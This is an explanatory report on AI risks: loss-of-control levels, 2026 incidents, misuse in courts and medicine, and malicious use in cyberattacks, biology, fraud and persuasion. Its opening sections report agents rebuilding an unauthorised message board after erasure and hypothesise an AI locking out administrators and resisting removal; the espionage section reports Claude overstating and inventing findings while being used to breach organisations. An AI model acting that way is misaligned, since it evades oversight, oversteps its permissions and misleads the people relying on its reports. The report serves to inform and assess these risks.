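
People who worry most about malfunction are usually thinking of something much worse than a stolen credential. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what writers mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They proposed three levels of loss of control, based on how much damage an event does and how hard it is to stop.

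| Level | Stopping the harm | Economic damage | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Fairly easy, at little or no cost | Below $1.4 billion | The wiped database and the unrequested purchase |
| Bounded loss of control | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | From $1.4 billion to just short of an existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
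| Strict loss of control | Impossible | An existential catastrophe, marked on their chart at about $550 trillion | Human extinction |

The lower threshold comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

By this standard, the known incidents of 2026 are deviations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face give no dollar figure for the damage in their accounts, but Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its records for further incidents. At $500,000 a day, the review would take more than seven years to cost $1.4 billion. The least costly of the 12 scenarios from the literature would cost about $30 billion. Eight of the 12 fall under bounded loss of control, and the other four end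 in extinction.

A reader could easily underestimate this gap from the chart in the study, which uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

Position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The national threshold is 62. A hypothetical $10 million breach would score 47, which looks close, but the threshold corresponds to a cost 140 times as high.

The Hugging Face case exposes a weakness in the scale. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). They argue that the two are nearly equivalent in the scenarios they plotted, but an event can do little damage and still be hard to stop. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board. Early in July the company rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, but within days the agents had set up another. The activity ended only after OpenAI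 began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, whereas AISI ended its incident within about an hour of the first alert. Neither incident did much damage, but a separate measure of persistence would give them very different scores.

The code of practice under the EU's AI Act describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this covers an agent that makes an unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues argue against such a broad reading, partly because the code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole European market. They also warn that using the term for minor failures could encourage false alarms, but they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of larger events.

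### What would make the harm worse

A malfunction would cross the $1.4 billion threshold only if the agent had more opportunity to do damage than the agents in these incidents did. Three changes would provide that opportunity, and there is some evidence about each.

Longer tasks give an agent more time to try doubtful methods after the legitimate ones have failed. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort mainly drove the July attack, and that some turned to riskier strategies the longer they worked. The same applies in offices. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a back-and-forth chat, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away. Korman has a product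 to sell, but his reasoning agrees with OpenAI's findings.

Wijk and colleagues found that a group of agents reached milestones its members could not have reached separately, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But the agents also duplicated work and got in one another's way, and some argued against particular tactics. A larger group therefore isn't automatically more dangerous, but it can keep going when individual members give up.

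The size of the loss probably depends most on what the system can access. The model that got into Medicare reached a statistics portal. If the same behaviour occurred in a system that controls hospital equipment or electricity supply, people could be hurt before anyone understood what was happening. Stix and colleagues therefore consider where people deploy a model, what it can reach from there and what it has permission to do, as well as its capabilities. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot wipe it, however badly the agent malfunctions.

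They expect people to grant more of this access, because companies and governments stand to gain from using capable agents in valuable and sensitive work. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster. A pure malfunction could trigger one, as could misalignment, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. They think it very likely that society would eventually face a loss-of-control threat once it reached this state.

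This argument is weakest on timing. Stix and colleagues, writing in 2025, consider it plausible that the threat will grow significantly within a couple of years, but they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. "Eventually" could mean soon or much later, and the expected harm by 2028 depends on which. They also assume that people will keep widening access despite the incidents. OpenAI has already paused some training and tightened its controls, though competition could lead it and others to do the opposite.

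The companies and investigators closest to the incidents disagree about the outlook. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and continued work on alignment can overcome this type of risk. It notes that only the newest of its three models stopped, but acknowledges that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

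Much of this disagreement depends on whether people will notice the next failures while they are still small. So far the record is mixed. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, and an open-source maintainer turned away AISI's agent. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had breached did not know until the company contacted them, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The outcome depended on alert people, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

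## People who use AI incorrectly

An alert maintainer stopped AISI's agent. When well-meaning people use AI incorrectly, there is often no one to catch the system's mistake, even though its makers may already know about that kind of error.

### From a fluent answer to a bad decision

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for rulings that support his argument. The chatbot writes by predicting likely sequences of words, so an invented ruling reads as smoothly as a real one. The lawyer takes the fluent answer as a sign of knowledge. He files the brief without looking up the rulings, because that would take the time he hoped to save. His opponent then has to search for rulings that do not exist, the judge has to deal with them, and the lawyer's own client may lose. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes a $21 million dispute between two oil companies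 in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented.

People often skip the check because of automation bias, or too much trust in a system's output. Good performance probably encourages this bias, because someone who has found fifty answers correct has little reason to examine the next one. But people can also trust AI too little. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone, so the assisted radiologists must have overruled some correct readings.

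Another mistake is to use a system for a task it can't do well. *Bot Mutiny* describes a police officer who uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim's statement that would get the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Copilot can write a moving statement, but it can't determine what the mother would have chosen to tell the court. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's four-year sentence and condemned the method. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) points out that people usually admit when a task is too hard for them, while a model attempts it and gives no sign that it is failing.

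Users also ask poor questions. Some of the participants studied by Bean and colleagues asked things like "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the chatbot towards one explanation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a controlled test of ten commercial models in academic writing, checked 69,557 references that the models gave when asked for citations. In a control condition without that request, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, so all the invented references came from requests to cite. Asking for sources is still reasonable, since careful readers are supposed to do it. The test also suggests a simple check, because keeping only the references on which at least three models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%.

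Relying on AI can also weaken the skill people need to notice mistakes. Carlini writes that language models are already harming students who lean on them and so fail to learn. One expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues feared that critical judgement would gradually erode as societies delegate more decisions. This loss is hard to measure because researchers have to let people use a tool for months, take it away and compare their work with that of people who never had it. Single-session experiments, including the one by Bean and colleagues, cannot detect the loss.

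### The experiment with medical scenarios

Bean and colleagues studied whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible person might consider.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

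The models did well on their own, at least at naming conditions. The table also shows how often they mentioned a relevant condition when the questions came from a participant rather than from a researcher with the full scenario.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
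| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a success rate of at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

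The models lost most of their advantage at two points. On average, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but in only 69% when participants described the symptoms themselves. The share fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Automation bias cannot explain this second drop, because these participants had received a correct suggestion and left it out. They were choosing from a confusing list, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so picking from the models' suggestions at random would have been nearly as accurate.

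The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never supplied more. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

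For ranking risks, the comparison with the control group matters more than the raw error rate. About 57% of all responses gave the wrong level of care, but people without a chatbot made that mistake about as often. The chatbots therefore did little or no harm to this decision, though they made people worse at working out what might be wrong.

The participants were also not ill. They received £2.25 each to imagine having common complaints, and real fear or pain might change how people use a chatbot. The experiment took place in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users will do better. Their results give reason for doubt, since the models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the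 participants' failures either. A company that relied on exam questions and simulated patients could therefore release a medical chatbot without discovering that people do poorly with it.

### What the counts leave out

Courts provide the best records of incorrect use, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes and judges write their findings down. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of cases involving "hallucinations", or content made up by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November.

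Each entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such content, usually an invented citation. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the entries include warnings as well as penalties, and a few cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database leaves out fake citations that no judge discussed. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped write, so we can't calculate an error rate from the total.

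Counts for one country can differ widely for the same reasons. Bot Mutiny reports at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, based on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments. Lee (2026) counts 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, but he covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

The trend is also uncertain. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he largely credits to better models. But decisions can reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 near the end of 2025. Subtracting Charlotin's 2026 cases from his latest total leaves 944 for the earlier years, so he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then. Similar additions could shrink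 or erase the decline. In Canada, a separate count reported in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) rose from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

Most recorded consequences are light. In October, Vaquill counted a financial penalty or fee award in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* puts all recorded monetary sanctions in the US at more than $1.15 million, less than a thousandth of the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues used for a national-level event. In Canada, 77% of 250 proceedings ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Charlotin told AFP, for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But sanctions do not measure all the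 harm, because they leave out many of the hours that courts and opponents spend looking for nonexistent rulings.

Medicine has no comparable database of mistakes, but ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety, publishes a prominent annual ranking of hazards. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* puts chatbots first among ten hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic systems and of substandard or falsified medical products. ECRI uses "misuse" mainly to mean incorrect use, by clinicians and staff as well as patients. In one test, it asked a chatbot whether an electrode used in surgery could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which would have put a real patient at risk of burns.

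ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first based on its judgement of which hazard needs attention, not a count of injuries. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard Report* says the organisation draws on member surveys, published research, laboratory tests and incident investigations. The announcement describes dangerous answers but does not give the number of patients harmed. ECRI tested only general chatbots. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that ECRI excluded products designed for health care, so the ranking does not assess those.

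### When small mistakes become a large harm

A simple formula shows why this harm can be both common and hard to see:

Total harm = answers people act on × share that are wrong × share of errors nobody catches × average loss

A more accurate AI model can lead to more uncaught errors if people check it less and use it more. As an invented example, suppose people act on a million answers, of which 10% are wrong, and catch half of the errors. Then 50,000 errors get through. A better model might be wrong only 1% of the time, but if its users trust it more and catch only a tenth of the errors, 9,000 still get through. If the better model also attracts ten times as much use, the number rises to 90,000. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes a similar tension. An analysis that Nature reported, which had not been peer reviewed, found that the newest models rarely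 or never invent sources. But Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warned that invented sources have become more common in scientific papers since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

The loss from each error is usually small. Carlini thinks AI mistakes could plausibly cause a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, or a few dollars each, which hardly anyone would report. Many victims would not know there was anything to report. A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening system may never learn why, and a patient who waits too long after consulting a chatbot may appear in hospital records only as a late arrival.

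Researchers can sometimes estimate how common such errors are without identifying each one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks the share of citations that match no known publication in four large collections of documents. Typing errors left some citations unmatched before language models existed, so the researchers subtract that earlier rate and attribute the excess to AI. Doing the same for bad medical advice would require knowing how often people made the same mistakes before language models.

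Even a low rate of harm can affect many people when millions rely on the same system. ECRI cites an OpenAI analysis in which more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. If wrong answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 400 people a day. The real rate is unknown, and the experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that some of these people would have made an equally bad decision without ChatGPT.

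A single mistake can also do great damage if the person who makes it has enough authority. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's temporary order against a Mississippi law that restricted how public schools teach diversity, equity and inclusion. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the order cited a nonexistent decision, included made-up passages of the legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out a later injunction in the case and reassigned it to another judge. The order affected teachers and pupils across the state, most of whom had no way to check the judge's sources.

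### Blaming the user or the design

Critics object that "user error" excuses the companies that make these products. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many people who cannot afford a lawyer. ECRI notes that developers program chatbots to sound confident and always give an answer, even an unreliable one. On this view, a person who believes a confident answer is using the product much as its makers should expect. The EU's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" reflects a similar idea.

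The medical experiment supports the critics. Some participants left out symptoms, but patients do the same with doctors, and doctors know to ask. Bean and colleagues conclude that chatbots for patients will need similar skills and developers should test them with real users before releasing them for health care.

Courts have been less sympathetic, especially to lawyers. According to AFP, one judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", then fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. A lawyer has a professional duty to verify what he files and knows how to look up a ruling. But even lawyers' mistakes are partly due to the design of their tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that research tools made for lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Someone who pays for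 a specialist tool has more reason to trust it than someone who asks a general chatbot.

How much a user is to blame depends on whether he could have caught the mistake. The lawyer could have, and so could the police officer, who needed no technical knowledge to see that a victim's statement should come from the victim. Bean's participants often could not tell which of two suggested conditions was right. People without a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a ruling, or where to look one up. They account for 59% of the US entries in Charlotin's database and 83% of the Canadian decisions examined, so the critics' objection has force in most of the cases that courts have recorded.

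Calling a harm "incorrect use" therefore describes how it happens but not who should prevent it. Training reaches one user at a time, while a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms or checked its own citations would help everyone who used it. A chatbot that refused legal or medical questions would also prevent mistakes, but users would lose the help it can give. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, has found that people without lawyers now submit more fictitious references, but also that their documents are better written than before.

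## People who use AI to do harm

Better-designed chatbots can help careless users, but they do little to stop someone who intends harm. If a chatbot refuses a fraudster's request, he can reword it, switch to another model or return to his old methods. Estimating malicious use therefore requires first establishing what such people could already do, and then where AI changes the result.

### The chain from intention to damage

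The harm depends on several quantities multiplied together:

Yearly harm = people who want to do harm × share with the means × attempts per person × share of attempts that defences miss × damage per success

The harm AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it. In a made-up example, 1,000 people want to rob companies online and 2% of them know how. Each of those 20 people makes five attempts a year, defences stop 90% of the attempts, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. Ten attacks succeed, and the victims lose $2 million a year.

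In an AI-assisted attack, the model mainly supplies knowledge or skill, so more people have the means to attack. If the share of people with the means rises from 2% to 6%, the loss triples to $6 million. In an AI-executed attack, an agent carries out most of the attack, so each attacker can make more attempts. If the original 20 people make 50 attempts each, the loss rises to $20 million. With both changes, it reaches $60 million. Defenders can use AI too, and if they stop 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the $60 million loss falls to $6 million.

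| Link | AI-assisted attack | AI-executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to do harm | Little direct change | Little direct change |
| People with the means | More, because the model supplies missing knowledge or skill | More, though somebody still has to direct the agent |
| Attempts | Somewhat more, because research and writing take less time | Many more, because agents can attack several targets at once |
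| Attempts that defences stop | A smaller share if the deception is more convincing | A smaller share if agents adapt faster than defenders |
| Damage per success | Larger if advice makes the attack more effective | Larger if agents find and sort more stolen data |

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, that one motivated person with AI could potentially accomplish what used to require teams of experts. That help matters a great deal for crimes that many people want to commit but few know how to. It matters less where something else holds attackers back, such as the lack of a laboratory.

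### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known AI-executed attack came from people who already had the means to mount cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts as it found them, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

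Human operators chose the targets for these agents, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being told to. The operators also approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in and deciding which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At the busiest times the agents carried out several operations per second, which no human team could match. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so its gain from AI was labour, which let it pursue more organisations at once with the same staff.

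The agents were also unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's account does not estimate the damage, and it cannot show how many of the targets the group would have breached without AI.

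Many security specialists doubted the account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident. The experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the agents' independence and understated the human role. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on a University of Melbourne website, criticises Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that normally let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. Outsiders also could not easily check Anthropic's account without those traces.

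Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), addresses part of that complaint. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and names the malicious software that one Russian-speaking group used. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's techniques in July. This supports the claim that the campaign happened, but Anthropic's account is still the only evidence of how much of the work AI did.

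Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The Russian-speaking group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another suspected affiliate breached a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 client organisations. It also stole login tokens covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

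Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misuse. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. That number is a minimum for Anthropic's products because it leaves out people the company did not catch. It also excludes people who used other companies' models.

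GTG-1002 had skilled staff before it used Claude, and the agents let them make many more attempts. Anthropic thinks AI also supplied the skill for the lone individuals, because each ran a campaign that would have needed many specialists a year earlier. If that is right, the distinction between helping with an attack and carrying it out matters less for cybercrime than it seems to, because an agent that can do the work can also make up for knowledge the attacker lacks.

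### A simulated attack on a company network

The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases did not use its Mythos models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what one of those models can do. AISI built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from first scouting to complete takeover, that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

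AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce that difference. A second simulation, which centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment, gives a clearer sign of progress because no model had completed it until the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

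In both simulations, the model started inside a network that nobody was defending, and it was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The test measures one link in the chain, whether an attacker has the means, but assumes that defences miss everything. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has gained access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

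AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend, partly because it has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and these models solve nearly all of them.

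Epoch AI, a research organisation, relays sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the capability is harmless, because a catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one. The criminals in Anthropic's cases mostly wanted data they could sell or hold to ransom.

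### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that defenders will eventually gain more from AI. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he traces insecure software to three causes. First, companies earn more by adding features than by fixing flaws, because others often bear the losses from an attack. Second, hospitals and city halls cannot afford staff to install every update and watch their networks around the clock. Third, people fall for deception.

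AI could help with each of these. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between adding features and making repairs. Agents could give a small charity the kind of security staff that only large firms have now. In the longer term, AI might make it practical to prove mathematically that complex software behaves as intended. Agents can be deceived too, but Barak notes that they fail in different ways from people, so a combination of the two could be safer than either alone.

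The usual reply is that attackers may adopt the technology first, and Barak accepts that this could happen in the short run. A criminal can try a new agent on the day it appears, while a hospital must first buy it, test it and make sure no update disables a machine that a patient depends on. The Russian-speaking group had already set agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it. Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, such attackers can now get around conventional detection faster than defenders can improve it.

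AISI found that Mythos Preview got further the more computing it used. If that continues, the writer Drew Breunig suggests, defenders will have to spend more on finding the flaws in a system than attackers spend on exploiting them (cited in Willison, 2026). This would favour widely used software, because its maker can pay for the search once and send the repair to everyone. An organisation with old or unusual software would have to pay for its own search, and would still be exposed if it installed repairs late.

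Barak's argument and the reply therefore concern different periods. Barak expects defenders to pull ahead in the medium term but does not predict when. Even if he is right, hospitals and other small organisations could face several worse years first, perhaps until the end of 2028. How bad those years are depends partly on who gets the strongest models early. Epoch AI reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Barak wants companies and governments to do more of this, especially for smaller organisations, and thinks speeding up defenders matters at least as much as blocking attackers.

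### Biological weapons

Barak is less sure about the balance in biology. Cyberattacks happen all the time, while attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons are very rare. An attacker must get materials, manufacturing and a way to distribute the weapon without being noticed. But he thinks biological weapons may depend more on information than the others do, because many people could obtain the equipment. If he is right, AI assistance could remove the main obstacle for some of those people.

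*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

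Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models evidently did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but a difference of one person is too small to show whether they helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

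Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small harmful effect is therefore possible, but these models are unlikely to have tripled the chances of success.

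Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description. The models also gave many wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices could seldom tell which answers were wrong. Similarly, in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did far better alone than when members of the public used them.

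The trial does not show what models can do in 2026. It ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues note that people are becoming more practised at using AI, and that newer tools for biologists make fewer mistakes with sequences, which were one of the main weaknesses. The trial also included only novices. People with training might gain more, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

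Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. The researchers let people attempt most tasks separately and supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from specialists and experienced forecasters, asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% per year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the second estimate fell to 0.4%.

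The laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about that fivefold increase. AI models already outperform experts on some written tests of this kind, but the novices who used them in the trial gained little. In a companion study, specialists and forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help. The people who answered the question about epidemics may have made the same mistake, though they also had to consider attackers more skilled than the trial's participants.

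These forecasts can be compared with only a few known attempts. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Such research often has legitimate uses too, so a blocked request doesn't prove that anyone intended an attack, and every block may hinder an honest scientist. Barak expects that models anyone can download will eventually offer the same advice, so he sees refusals as a way to gain time for early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and better screening of DNA orders.

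### Fraud

Criminals can commit fraud without a laboratory or an unusual motive, and many victims report it. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) included a section on AI for the first time in its annual report on online crime for 2025. Complaints that referred to AI involved losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports 22,364 such complaints out of just over a million, and total losses of $20.9 billion. Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

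The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI increases the loss from a given fraud, because investment scams account for $632 million of the AI total, and these scams can take a person's savings with or without AI.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The FBI told The Register, in a comment that Shadow AI Watch quotes, that it identifies these cases from victims' statements and keywords in their complaints. Many victims cannot know that software wrote the messages or imitated the voice they heard, and the bureau says the number may be too low. But a keyword search might also pick up a fake investment in an AI company, even if the fraudster used no AI.

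The $893 million also doesn't measure how much AI added to fraud, because fraudsters would have taken some of the money with older tools. Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the AI-related fraud would have happened without AI, it would explain only about a fifth of that increase.

### Persuasion

Most fraud depends on persuading the victim, as does political manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study led from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

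In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. They were randomly assigned to talk with either a person or an AI model arguing for the proposal. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about something neutral.

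The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Some returned after coaching sessions where they practised against the AI model and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
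| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The difference came mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 for the limited version. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. A dishonest user therefore loses little persuasive power by letting the model invent facts.

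In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A propagandist would therefore have to repeat the conversation or time it close to the vote. Fading protects much less against fraud, because the victim may pay the same day.

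The experiments establish that a criminal no longer needs to be persuasive, or to hire people who are, to hold many convincing conversations at once. They do not show how much money criminals could take this way. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for pay, while a fraudster first has to get and keep someone's attention. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also much easier than transferring savings.

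### Losses now and extreme outcomes

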